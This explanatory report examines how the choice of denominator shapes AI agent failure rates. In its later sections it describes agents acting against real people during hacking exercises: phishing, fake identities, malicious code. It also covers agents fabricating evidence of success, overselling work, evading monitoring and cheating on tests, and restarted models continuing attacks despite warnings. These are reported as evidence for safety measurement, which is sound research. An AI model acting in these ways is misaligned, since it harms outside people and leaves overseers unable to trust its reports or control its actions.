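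But the tasks may be identical, and Agent B may use five times as many actions because it retries, strays from the task or checks its work repeatedly. The user then faces a 20% chance of failure instead of 8% for the same job. Agent B still has the lower per-action rate because its extra actions make the denominator larger. An agent could nearly halve its per-action failure rate by adding a harmless, unnecessary step after each action it takes.

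Hospitals have had the same problem measuring infections caused by urinary catheters. The usual measure divides infections by device-days, the total number of days patients had a catheter in place. *Reporting Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infections* (Wright, Kharasch and colleagues, 2011) studied a group of hospitals that set out to use fewer catheters. Catheter use fell from 0.36 to 0.28 device-days per patient-day. Infections per 10,000 patient-days fell from 28.2 to 23.2, a statistically significant drop. Infections per 1,000 device-days rose from 7.79 to 8.28, which could have been chance.

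Infections per patient-day equal infections per device-day times device-days per patient-day, just as failures per episode equal failures per action times actions per episode. The program prevented infections mainly by reducing catheter use. The standard measure, infections per device-day, can't capture that benefit because catheter use is its denominator. Wright and colleagues conclude that the measure can hide a program's success and reward hospitals that don't try to reduce catheter use. Similarly, a developer could make each task safer by removing an agent's needless actions and still see the per-action rate get worse.

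Other evidence suggests that the choice of denominator often makes little difference. *Denominator Doesn't Matter* compared infection rates and hospital rankings by device-days and by bed-days across 120 American veterans' hospitals, and concluded that the choice didn't matter. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' findings. If all hospitals use catheters about equally often, the two denominators are nearly proportional and give nearly the same ranking. Likewise, per-episode and per-action rates will usually give similar comparisons of two agents that take similar numbers of actions and whose failures are similarly spread. The comparisons diverge when one agent works much longer than the other, which is common when a developer compares a new agent with an old one.

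Failure counts still need a denominator. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, examined 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test cars from four companies dropped out of self-driving mode on California roads. The companies ranked differently by number of events than by events per mile, because some had driven much farther than others. The activity in which a failure could have occurred is called the *exposure*. Mileage measures it for cars, and Pan and colleagues name task-hours and tool calls as possible equivalents for agents.

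Tool calls are a weaker measure of exposure than miles. A passenger wants to travel a certain distance, so mileage roughly measures the service itself, even if a car sometimes takes a detour. Users don't want tool calls for their own sake. The count also depends on how the agent groups operations into calls. One agent in *DeployBench* used 10 commands per task, which contained 115 operations.

Dividing failures by the number of completed tasks comes closer to measuring what users want. Agent B had 20 failures and Agent A had eight, so B has the lower rate only if it completes more than two and a half times as many tasks as A. If B completes 90 of its 100 tasks and A completes 30, B has 0.22 failures per completed task and A has 0.27. If A completes 60 instead, its rate falls to 0.13, well below B's.

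This measure mixes safety with skill. An agent that gets better at its job improves its score without behaving any more safely, and one that rightly declines a dangerous task gets no credit. The numerator also has to include failures from tasks the agent never finished.

In tests of robot arms, Fan and colleagues measured the share of all runs that succeeded at the task but broke a safety rule. OpenVLA-7B had the lowest figure of the 18 control models in the tabletop tests, at 10.8%. But it broke a rule in 22.6% of its runs, and its violations were the third worst on the severity index. Its figure on the first measure was low because many of its unsafe runs also failed at the task and so weren't counted.

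When two agents attempt the same tasks, the per-episode rate is the fairest single measure for comparing how often they go wrong, especially if it is reported with the number of tasks each agent completed. The per-action rate is better for predicting how many failures will occur in a known amount of work, but a newer agent with a lower per-action rate isn't necessarily safer to use.

When two agents are tested on different tasks, no choice of denominator can fully correct for the difference, so it is better to test both at several task lengths. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security research, recommends that benchmarks vary task length and report how performance declines. Agents A and B could each attempt the same short and long jobs. If B went wrong less often on both, it would be the safer agent, and its 20% would reflect the bigger jobs its testers had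 set.

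## Why do failures gather in long episodes?

Failures could gather in long episodes for at least five reasons. More actions give an agent more chances to fail. Hard tasks may produce both long episodes and failures. An agent that has gone wrong may work for longer because it keeps retrying or repairing the wrong thing. One violation may lead to more of the same kind. The agent may also lose track of its instructions as the episode grows. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and they call for different ways of calculating the failure rate, because length sometimes causes failures and sometimes results from them.

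Most of the research is about agents failing at their tasks rather than acting unsafely. The two overlap only partly, since an agent can delete someone's data and still complete its task. The evidence below is about task failure unless otherwise noted.

### More actions, more chances

Suppose every action carries the same risk of failure, p, whatever happened before it. The chance of completing one action without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of completing n actions without one is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

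**1 − (1 − p)^n**

In the earlier 100-episode example, the short episodes had five failures in 1,980 actions, so p is about 0.25%. At that risk, the chance of at least one failure is 4.9% in an episode of 20 actions, 40% in one of 200, and 99.4% in one of 2,000. We should therefore expect the long episode to contain a failure, and this alone isn't evidence that the agent behaved worse in it.

At the short episodes' rate, 2,000 actions should produce about five failures, and chance would practically never produce the 45 observed. Something other than exposure has to account for the other 40 or so.

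If exposure were the only cause, the per-action rate would describe the agent well, and a reader could use the formula to convert it into a per-episode rate for jobs of any length.

### Is the risk constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents face a roughly constant risk of failure. Ord used data from METR, a research organization that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mainly technical ones such as programming. METR measured a task's length by how long people took to complete it.

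Suppose task length is measured by how many minutes a human would need, and an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer. As with radioactive decay, the agent has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

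If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times (ln 0.8/ln 0.5) the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to 0.32, given the noise. However, METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts the 80% lengths at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% lengths, which is below the ratio that constant risk predicts.

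Ord gave up the constant-risk view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, doubling the length of a task that an agent completes half the time lowers its success rate to 35%, compared with 25% under constant risk.

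Falling risk would make the 45 failures even harder to explain, because long episodes should then have fewer failures per action than short ones. But a curve drawn across different tasks can't show how the risk changes within a task. Suppose that half the tasks of every length carry a constant 1% risk per step and half carry a constant 10%. An agent would complete 62.7% of the 10-step tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, it would complete 39.3% of the 20-step tasks, which is 62.7% squared. It would actually complete 47.0% of them, so the risk would seem to fall.

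Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to a 2025 essay. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, however accurately researchers measure the curve.

Varying the length of one kind of task removes some of this problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) used this method in 10,664 episodes and compared three curves for how success declines with length in each pairing of model and task type. Constant risk fitted best in 28 of 36 pairings. In the other eight, success stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then collapsed. Constant risk is therefore a reasonable first guess for task failure, but a poor one for a strong model close to its limit.

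These curves also can't show whether an agent that has done one unsafe thing is more likely to do another, because they record only whether the agent completed the task.

### Harder tasks take longer

Failed episodes are usually longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three coding agents on two versions of SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark. Failed episodes averaged about 20 to 49 more steps than successful ones on the first version and 28 to 74 more on the second. Each thought, action and result counts as a separate step.

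The lengths of failed episodes also varied more than those of successful ones. On the first version, the longest success by the agent Prometheus took 192 steps and its longest failure took 691. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that failures are of two kinds, those that end fairly quickly and those that are long and unpredictable. Most of the very long episodes in a data set would then be failures of the second kind.

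Task difficulty could explain this pattern even if nothing in the agent itself links length to failure. Hard tasks take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds, and the agent is less likely to succeed at them. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tested this on 9,374 episodes in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 software repairs. For every agent, failed episodes were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. Every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved.

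Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared episodes on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The relation reversed, with successful episodes averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. The successful episodes were longer on 63% of the tasks. Much of the apparent link between length and failure had come from differences between tasks.

This doesn't show that extra steps make an agent more successful. Within each task, the comparison is between different agents, and the better ones tended to read more code before editing and spend more of their steps on testing. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the data can't show whether an agent's failures are longer than its own successes on the same task. The cleanest test would be to have one agent repeat each task many times.

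Task difficulty could produce unsafe actions in a similar way. In the imaginary building-permit office described earlier, an outstanding inspection blocks the job. An obstacle like that can both lengthen the episode and give the agent an opportunity to exceed its authority.

If task difficulty is the main cause, neither the per-action nor the per-episode failure rate will hold for a different mix of tasks. A tester can give each task equal weight by comparing two agents on each task and averaging the differences. If one task produces nearly all the long episodes, the tester also needs to report its results separately, because the overall rate may depend more on whether the test includes that task than on which agent is tested.

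### Failure can prolong an episode

An agent usually stops when it completes its task, but one that has gone wrong may continue until it gives up or reaches a step cap. In that case, the failure makes the episode long.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed episodes from agents working at a command line. The agents combined seven models with three kinds of surrounding software. Human annotators, helped by a language model's draft, marked the error that decided each outcome and the point after which the agent never recovered. The median failed episode had 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and half the episodes had passed the point of no recovery by about step 12.

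Only 18% of the agents stopped soon after that point. The annotators sorted the episodes by what the agent mostly did next:

| After the point of no recovery | Share of failed episodes | Median further steps | Share of all further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon | 18% | 2 | 4% |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 21 | 39% |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 | 29% |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 9 | 15% |
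| Fabricated evidence of success | 15% | 8 | 13% |

Wrong repairs and repetition together accounted for 39% of the failed episodes but 68% of the steps after the point of no recovery. Most of the activity after that point therefore came from agents that were stuck. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may recover more often or stop sooner. The study also left out runs that ended abnormally, which may have removed some long episodes.

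Annotators who know how an episode ended may see a turning point where there was none. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured turning points by experiment instead. They took failed software-repair episodes, restored the state of the computer at various steps, and let the agent continue many times from each one. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success at that step. In one episode, nine of 32 continuations succeeded when started just before a file search that led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and none of 32 succeeded when started just after it.

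In 47 episodes from the main agent, the step with the largest drop in the chance of success came a median of 28% of the way through the episode. In 60 episodes from a second, weaker agent, the median was 27%. So in a typical failure, the agent did most of its work after the most damaging step. This roughly matches the command-line study, where step 7 of 27 is about a quarter of the way through.

Both medians are approximate. When Shen and colleagues simulated their method, it found the exact step only 28% of the time. Most of the failures (30 of the 47 and 40 of the 60) were also gradual, with no single step accounting for half of the loss. Shen and colleagues chose the episodes from tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so they are not a random sample of failures.

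Shen and colleagues' results also cast doubt on studies that rely on reading the logs. At 66% of the steps that language-model judges had marked as the main agent's first mistake, its chance of success did not drop. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance of success still did not drop at five of the ten human-marked steps that were tested.

When failure prolongs an episode, harmless retries add actions but no violations, so they lower the per-action violation rate and leave the per-episode rate unchanged. If the extra work leads to a violation in an otherwise clean episode, the per-episode rate rises, as it should.

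### One failure leads to another

Rahman and colleagues also labeled individual steps as correct or incorrect. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step but 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

These numbers could mean that errors lead to more errors, but they could also arise if some episodes were error-prone throughout. Suppose that nine in ten episodes have a 1% chance of error at every step, the tenth has a 50% chance, and no step affects the next. Across all episodes, a step would be wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 43% of the time after a wrong one, which is close to the real figures for software repair.

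The kinds of mistakes provide better evidence. Two language-model judges classified each mistake as a fresh error or a consequence of an earlier one. Fresh errors fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of an episode to 39% in the last third, so a larger share of the later mistakes resulted from earlier ones. The judges agreed only moderately well on this distinction, so the size of the change is less certain than its direction.

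Even if one wrong step does cause the next, a run of 45 violations needs a more lasting cause. If the chance of an error depended only on the previous step, the figures above would imply streaks averaging 1.7 wrong steps in software repair and 2.4 in computer use. One more lasting cause is an agent's mistaken belief that it has permission, because every later action that depends on the belief may count as another violation. The AISI incident, in which most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one agent's sustained activity, may be an example.

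One way to check for persistence is to count only the first failure in each episode, along with the actions up to and including it. In the 100-episode example, suppose the five short failing episodes failed halfway through, at action 10, and the long episode first failed at action 400. The 94 clean episodes contribute 1,880 actions, the five short failing ones contribute 50 and the long one contributes 400. That makes six first failures in 2,330 actions, or 0.26%.

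The short episodes alone have five first failures in 1,930 actions, which is also 0.26%. The agent was therefore no more likely to fail in the long episode than in the others until its first violation. After that, it failed 44 times in 1,600 actions, or 2.75%, more than ten times as often. The problem would be what happens after a violation, and stopping the agent at the first one would have prevented almost all of the failures.

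If the first failure had instead come at action 20, and the others had been spread evenly over the rest of the episode, it would be harder to tell persistence from a task that was dangerous from the start.

The first-failure rate and the per-episode rate both count a persistent violation once. This makes them suitable for measuring how often an agent starts to misbehave, but not for estimating the damage.

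### Losing track of instructions

In a long episode, an instruction from the beginning becomes a small part of a large text. Context compaction could make this worse if the summary leaves out a restriction. In either case, the risk per action would rise as the episode went on.

Zhao's experiments offer some support. A reasoning model worked through a chain of small sums, in which each answer fed into the next. Some problems had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed.

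Zhao found the same effect in three further experiments, one of them with a second model. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens for the first model. The risk also rose within the 48-step problems. The model got all 48 steps right far less often than it would have if the risk had stayed constant or fallen.

These were arithmetic problems that a model answered in a single response, without tools or safety rules, and the added text was short compared with what builds up over a thousand actions. The experiments show that the same steps can become harder as part of a longer task, but not that agents forget restrictions.

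Some evidence also suggests that researchers can mistake other problems for forgetting. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to find a piece of information, carry out several other actions and then use what it had found. An older model often failed. In most of those failures it had never found the information, even though the result looked like poor memory. In a larger experiment with eight actions in between, 205 of the 210 runs that found the information succeeded.

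That result did not hold for a newer model, which often failed after finding the information. Forgetting may therefore matter more for some models than for others. Eight actions is also a short gap.

In the command-line study, 14.9% of the decisive errors involved ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement. Since half of all decisive errors came by step 7, many of these agents had probably overlooked the requirement rather than forgotten it during a long conversation.

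Comparing the failure rates of early and late actions can falsely suggest that instructions fade, because late actions exist only in long episodes, which may differ from short ones in other ways. Suppose the 45 failures in the made-up long episode were spread evenly, so that its risk was 2.25% per action throughout. Pooled over all 100 episodes, the first 20 actions would have a failure rate of about 0.27%, because 99 of the episodes are short and most of those have no failures. Actions after the 20th would have a rate of 2.25%. The pooled rate would rise about eightfold even though the risk stayed constant within every episode.

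The fair comparison is between early and late actions in the same long episodes. If the failure rate per action rises between them, no single rate describes the agent, and a rate measured in 20-action tests will be too low for 2,000-action jobs. The tester then needs to run long tests and report the rate for each stage of an episode.

### What do we know about unsafe actions?

Rahman and colleagues also searched all their episodes for unsafe actions and found 65, or about one for every 1,200 steps. Most were serious and destructive, such as deleting files or data. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Some occurred in episodes that the benchmark scored as solved.

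Many of the 65 unsafe actions came late in long episodes. As the context filled up, for instance, some agents deleted files or freed other resources to keep going. This is consistent with problems building up over an episode, but it doesn't establish that the risk per action rises. Long episodes contain many late actions, so some unsafe ones would occur there even at a constant risk. Estimating the risk at each stage would require counting the safe actions too, and dividing 65 unsafe actions among several stages would leave few in each.

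The command-line study has firmer evidence on when one kind of dishonesty begins. Agents fabricated success in 26% of the failed episodes, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery. This timing suggests that failing at a task can lead to unsafe behavior, so anything that makes tasks harder may also make agents less honest about the results.

However, fabrication was not especially common in the longest episodes. When fabrication was the agent's main activity after the point of no recovery, the episode continued for a median of eight more steps, compared with 21 for wrong repairs. Some kinds of unsafe behavior may therefore gather in long episodes more than others. An agent has more opportunity to make destructive attempts to keep a job going in a long episode, while a false report of success can end an episode early.

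A good way to investigate a long episode with many violations is to repeat it. If the same agent attempts the task ten more times and usually produces long episodes full of violations, the task is probably responsible. If the other attempts are short and clean, the cause lies in something that happened during the original episode. The tester can then adapt the method Shen and colleagues used for task failure, restarting the agent from just before and just after its first violation. More violations in the restarts from just after it would be direct evidence that one violation leads to another.

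## How do real incident figures change when they are counted differently?

The AISI incident of July 2026 amounts to 19 failures, 10 or one, depending on whether we count actions, runs or incidents. AISI was testing how well agents could break into a cyber range, a simulated computer network with a protected piece of data hidden in it. It tested seven models on two ranges in 122 runs. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organizations. AISI cataloged 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm. The AI Incident Database lists them all under one entry, *Incident 1633*.

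Most of the actions came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and the rest from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions | Per-episode rate | Unsanctioned actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 20.9% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2.9% | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8.2% | 0.16 |

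The overall rate of 8.2% depends on how often AISI ran each model, and it doesn't describe any one of them. Mythos 5 had 35% of the runs. If AISI had run all seven models equally often and their rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 3.4%.

The zero for the other five models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had only about nine runs each. A model that failed as often as Mythos 5 would still have about a 12% chance of getting through nine runs without a failure.

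### How much came from one run?

AISI doesn't regard the 19 cases as separate incidents and attributes them mainly to one agent's sustained activity. The published counts show that they were less concentrated than in the made-up example, where one long episode held 45 of the 50 failures. Mythos 5's 17 actions occurred in nine runs, with at least one in each, so no run can have had more than nine, which is less than half of the 19.

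*AISI's Agents Went Off-Script* (2026), an article by Hyrax, which sells code-review software, puts the number in the most serious run at seven. The line of activity that AISI describes must therefore have continued across several runs, or have stood out more for its severity than for its share of the count.

One of the 122 runs (0.8%) had seven of the 19 unsanctioned actions (37%). Leaving it out lowers Mythos 5's per-episode rate only slightly, from 20.9% to 19.0%, but lowers the model's unsanctioned actions per run by 40%, from 0.40 to 0.24.

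The figure of seven also depends on how the investigators grouped events. AISI's timeline of the run spans 34.5 hours. *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026), a summary of AISI's technical report, lists five deceptive emails, several fake accounts and a submission of malicious code in the run. Counted separately, these come to at least eight, so some of the seven must combine several steps. A grader who counted every email and account would have reached a higher total, and this run would probably have had a larger share of it.

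A per-action rate requires the total number of tool calls, which AISI's public account doesn't include. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages. That works out to one unsanctioned action per 11,000 messages. This is a poor substitute for a per-action rate because the number of tool calls per message varies and one "unsanctioned action" can cover many steps. Without a breakdown of messages by model, the figure also can't show whether Mythos 5 misbehaved more often for the same amount of work or simply worked longer.

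These runs were unusually long, averaging about 1,740 messages each. Pignati reports that the institute is also rescanning about 40,000 earlier test samples for similar behavior, and that these contain four million messages, or about 100 each.

If the rescan finds nothing and someone adds the old samples to the denominator, the per-episode rate would fall about 330-fold, from 8.2% to 0.025%. The per-message rate would fall only 20-fold, because the old episodes are much shorter on average. Someone who wanted to make the incident look rare could truthfully cite the per-episode rate.

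### Linked runs and unfinished runs

The per-episode rate is harder to interpret because the episodes weren't independent trials. One agent left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, and AISI found that agents in later runs discovered and used them. Whether a later run went wrong may therefore have depended on an earlier one.

If every Mythos 5 failure after the first depended on leftovers from other agents, only one run in 43 (2.3%) would have failed on its own. If the leftovers made no difference, the rate remains nine in 43 (20.9%). Narrowing that range would require reading the nine failed runs in the order they happened, to see which ones went out of bounds before finding anything left by another agent.

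Some runs may also have ended too early to count fairly. AISI stopped every run still in progress within an hour of the first alert. A run stopped before any violation counts as clean, even if the agent would have committed one a few hours later.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding its scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. The 20.9% is an average over both sound and broken tasks, and it might have been lower if all the instructions had been correct.

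Even with these complications, nine failing runs are good evidence that Mythos 5 was prone to exceed its bounds in this exercise, but they are little evidence of how agents behave in everyday work. The failure rate of roughly 8% per run comes from very long hacking exercises with safeguards off, and nine of the ten failing runs used a single model. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is in other settings. Hyrax nevertheless applies the 8% to coding agents that handle dozens of tasks a day and concludes that such events would recur. At that rate, a team whose agents did 24 tasks a day would see about two such events a day.

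### Restarting the most serious run

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the institute used restarts to study the most serious run. They started from a summary of the agent's work just before it submitted the malicious code, corrected wording that described real people as simulated, and let models continue for up to 50 rounds with a simulator in place of the internet.

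In some restarts, the summary included as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 restarts with all 16 clarifications. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 restarts. Overall, ten models continued the attack or prepared to in 42% of 2,250 restarts.

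The same model repeatedly does the same thing when restarted from the same point, so the original run is hard to dismiss as a freak event. But the restarts don't show how often a run would end this way. That probability is the chance that an agent reaches such a point multiplied by the chance that it attacks from there, and the restarts measure only the second. If one run in a thousand got that far and every one of those led to an attack, the overall rate would be 0.1%.

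### A hundred simulated scenarios

To find out how widespread the behavior was, Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, with two to five attempts at each. The table shows how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Samples | Share with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
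| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Six of the eight models did it at least once, so the problem was not limited to one run or one model. Each scenario supplies only 1% of a model's samples, so Mythos 5's 60% must come from at least 60 scenarios. But a single scenario could have produced all of Opus 5's 1%, which is about five samples.

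The 60% is much higher than Mythos 5's 20.9% in the real incident, even though it counts only attempted deliveries and the 20.9% counts any unsanctioned action. Much of the difference probably arises because each sample opened with a summary of earlier, failed attempts at the exercise, so the agent started in a position it would otherwise have reached only after a long, unsuccessful episode. The 60% therefore describes agents that are already stuck, and an agent starting a new task may solve it before getting stuck.

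The ratio between the two models' failure rates differed less between the incident and the scenarios than the rates themselves did. Mythos 5 failed about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in the incident and almost nine times as often in the scenarios. Some of that agreement is luck, because GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in the incident comes from a single failing run, and a second would have halved the ratio.

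Opus 4.8's 8% is probably too low. Its reasoning was so long that 153 of its 200 samples stopped when they hit the limit on how much text the model can take in. The model created a fake identity in 27% of samples but influenced a human reviewer in only 6%. The gap between those two figures was smaller for the other models, which suggests that many of Opus 4.8's attacks were cut off before they could finish. The longest episodes still count in the denominator, but their later actions are missing.

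Some models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may not carry over to real systems. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that the exercise was testing their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the drop from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 comes from better behavior rather than from recognizing the test more often.

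### Anthropic's four incidents

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. It later found a fourth, from January. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Three incidents were single runs, and the fourth was a set of four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same target. Opus 4.7 therefore accounts for more than half of the runs but only a quarter of the incidents.

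Counting in units smaller than a run would give some incidents a larger share of the total. In its one run, Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious software package, and 15 systems installed it. That run could count as one failure, as three if each version counts separately, or as 15 if each system does.

Changing the denominator makes a much bigger difference to the incident rate. Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking exercise. The Hacker News (2026) puts the number of transcripts at 141,006. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those more closely. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

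| Denominator | Transcripts | Runs in the known incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Second scan, transcripts with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Second scan, all transcripts | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

Between the first row and the last, the number of runs rises by one and the rate falls about 2,900-fold. A reader who saw only the two rates might think the models had become thousands of times safer, or that the rates described different behavior.

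Neither rate measures the general risk that a Claude model will attack a real system. The 481 million transcripts include runs from reinforcement-learning environments, where models practice tasks during training, as well as many tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of subagents. In many of these transcripts, the model probably had no reason or means to attack anything, so they increase the denominator without adding opportunities for an attack.

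The first denominator is more accurate, but it has errors in both directions. It includes exercises in which Claude could have had internet access but did not, which makes the rate too low. It also leaves out a set of transcripts that did have access, including the fourth incident.

The most useful denominator would be the number of hacking exercises in which the internet was open but the agent had been told it was closed. If there were 10,000 such exercises, seven bad runs would be a rate of 0.07%. If there were 100, the rate would be 7%, which would alarm anyone who runs such exercises and would still be compatible with the figure of one in 69 million.

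Counting transcripts also gives a 34-hour run the same weight as a subagent's log of a few seconds. If, for illustration, the average transcript covered one minute of work, the 481 million transcripts would total about eight million hours, and the seven runs between 70 and 238 hours. The seven runs would then make up one in 69 million transcripts but at least one in 115,000 hours. As a measure of how much of an agent's working time goes into attacks of this kind, the rate per transcript could be too low by a factor of hundreds.

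Rates from reconstructions of the incident are far higher. When Anthropic simulated a similar exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. These rates describe what a model does once it is in such a situation, while the figure of one in 69 million mostly reflects how rarely that situation arises in a huge and varied collection.

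Even rates from two simulations can differ widely. In the scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues, Opus 5 had a rate of 1% and Mythos 5.1 had a rate of 0.3%, so Anthropic's 30% is 30 times the first rate and 100 times the second. The two tests counted somewhat different acts. Anthropic's exercise also had no solution within its stated scope, so the agent had to either fail or break the rules. A reader would need to know which kind of task an agent will face before using either figure.

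The outcome of a single run also depends partly on chance. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the systems as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. A table of incidents would list the original run as one of the milder ones, although most repetitions would have ended worse.

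The seven runs are best treated as a minimum count. They show that at least four Claude models could spend many hours attacking real systems when an exercise was set up badly. Anthropic's later search makes it less likely that the collection holds other cases as serious, but it doesn't count milder ones and could have missed cases, as the first search did.

### Severe misconduct in everyday sessions

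Data from ordinary work avoid some of these problems, because nobody designed the tasks to provoke misconduct and the denominator includes every session. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, the collection of open-source developers' sessions described earlier, and the rest came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

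A language-model judge looked for two behaviors. *Overselling* means telling the user that work is more complete or better checked than it is, and *monitor evasion* means weakening the monitoring or review of the agent's work without permission. The judge marked a case as severe if the behavior was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had significant consequences.

| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
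|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Zhang's summary gives a rate of around 2% for each behavior, but this applies only to SWE-chat, where it implies about 95 sessions with severe monitor evasion. Over both collections together, each rate is about 1.1%. Because the 2% comes directly after the figure of 8,600 sessions, a reader could easily conclude that about 170 of those sessions contained severe monitor evasion.

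The pooled rate depends on how many sessions each collection happened to supply, so it isn't more accurate than the separate rates. If there had been ten times as many of Transluce's own sessions, with the same rates within each collection, the overall rate of severe monitor evasion would have fallen to about 0.2%. The separate rates are more informative, but they differ so much that a company with its own users and agents can't assume either applies to it.

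Adding the two behaviors' percentages would also be a mistake, since one session can contain both. The share of SWE-chat sessions with at least one severe case is between 1.9% and about 3.7%.

As in tests, a rate per session ignores repeated violations and depends on session length. Persistence is one way a case can qualify as severe, and long sessions give more opportunity for it. If SWE-chat's sessions tend to be longer than Transluce's, that could explain part of the gap between their figures, though probably not all.

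The rates can't be used to rank the models either. Zhang warns that each model ran on a different, non-random set of sessions, so a high rate may come from longer sessions or harder work.

The SWE-chat rates are the figures in this section closest to what an ordinary user would want to know. A user could expect roughly 19 of every 1,000 similar sessions, with similar agents, to involve severe monitor evasion.

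### A list without a denominator

Some collections of incidents can't be used to calculate a rate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR began collecting them for a report on February and March 2026. Eighteen came from its own tests of what agents can do, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

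METR's tests turned up more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it listed the 18 that seemed most interesting. Even a full list wouldn't give a rate without the number of attempts. A hundred cheating solutions would be 10% of 1,000 attempts but 0.1% of 100,000.

Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. METR included only incidents that a public document described in enough detail, so a company that publishes more about its failures will have more entries. The counts therefore don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Growth in the list over time could likewise reflect worse behavior, more use of agents or more openness.

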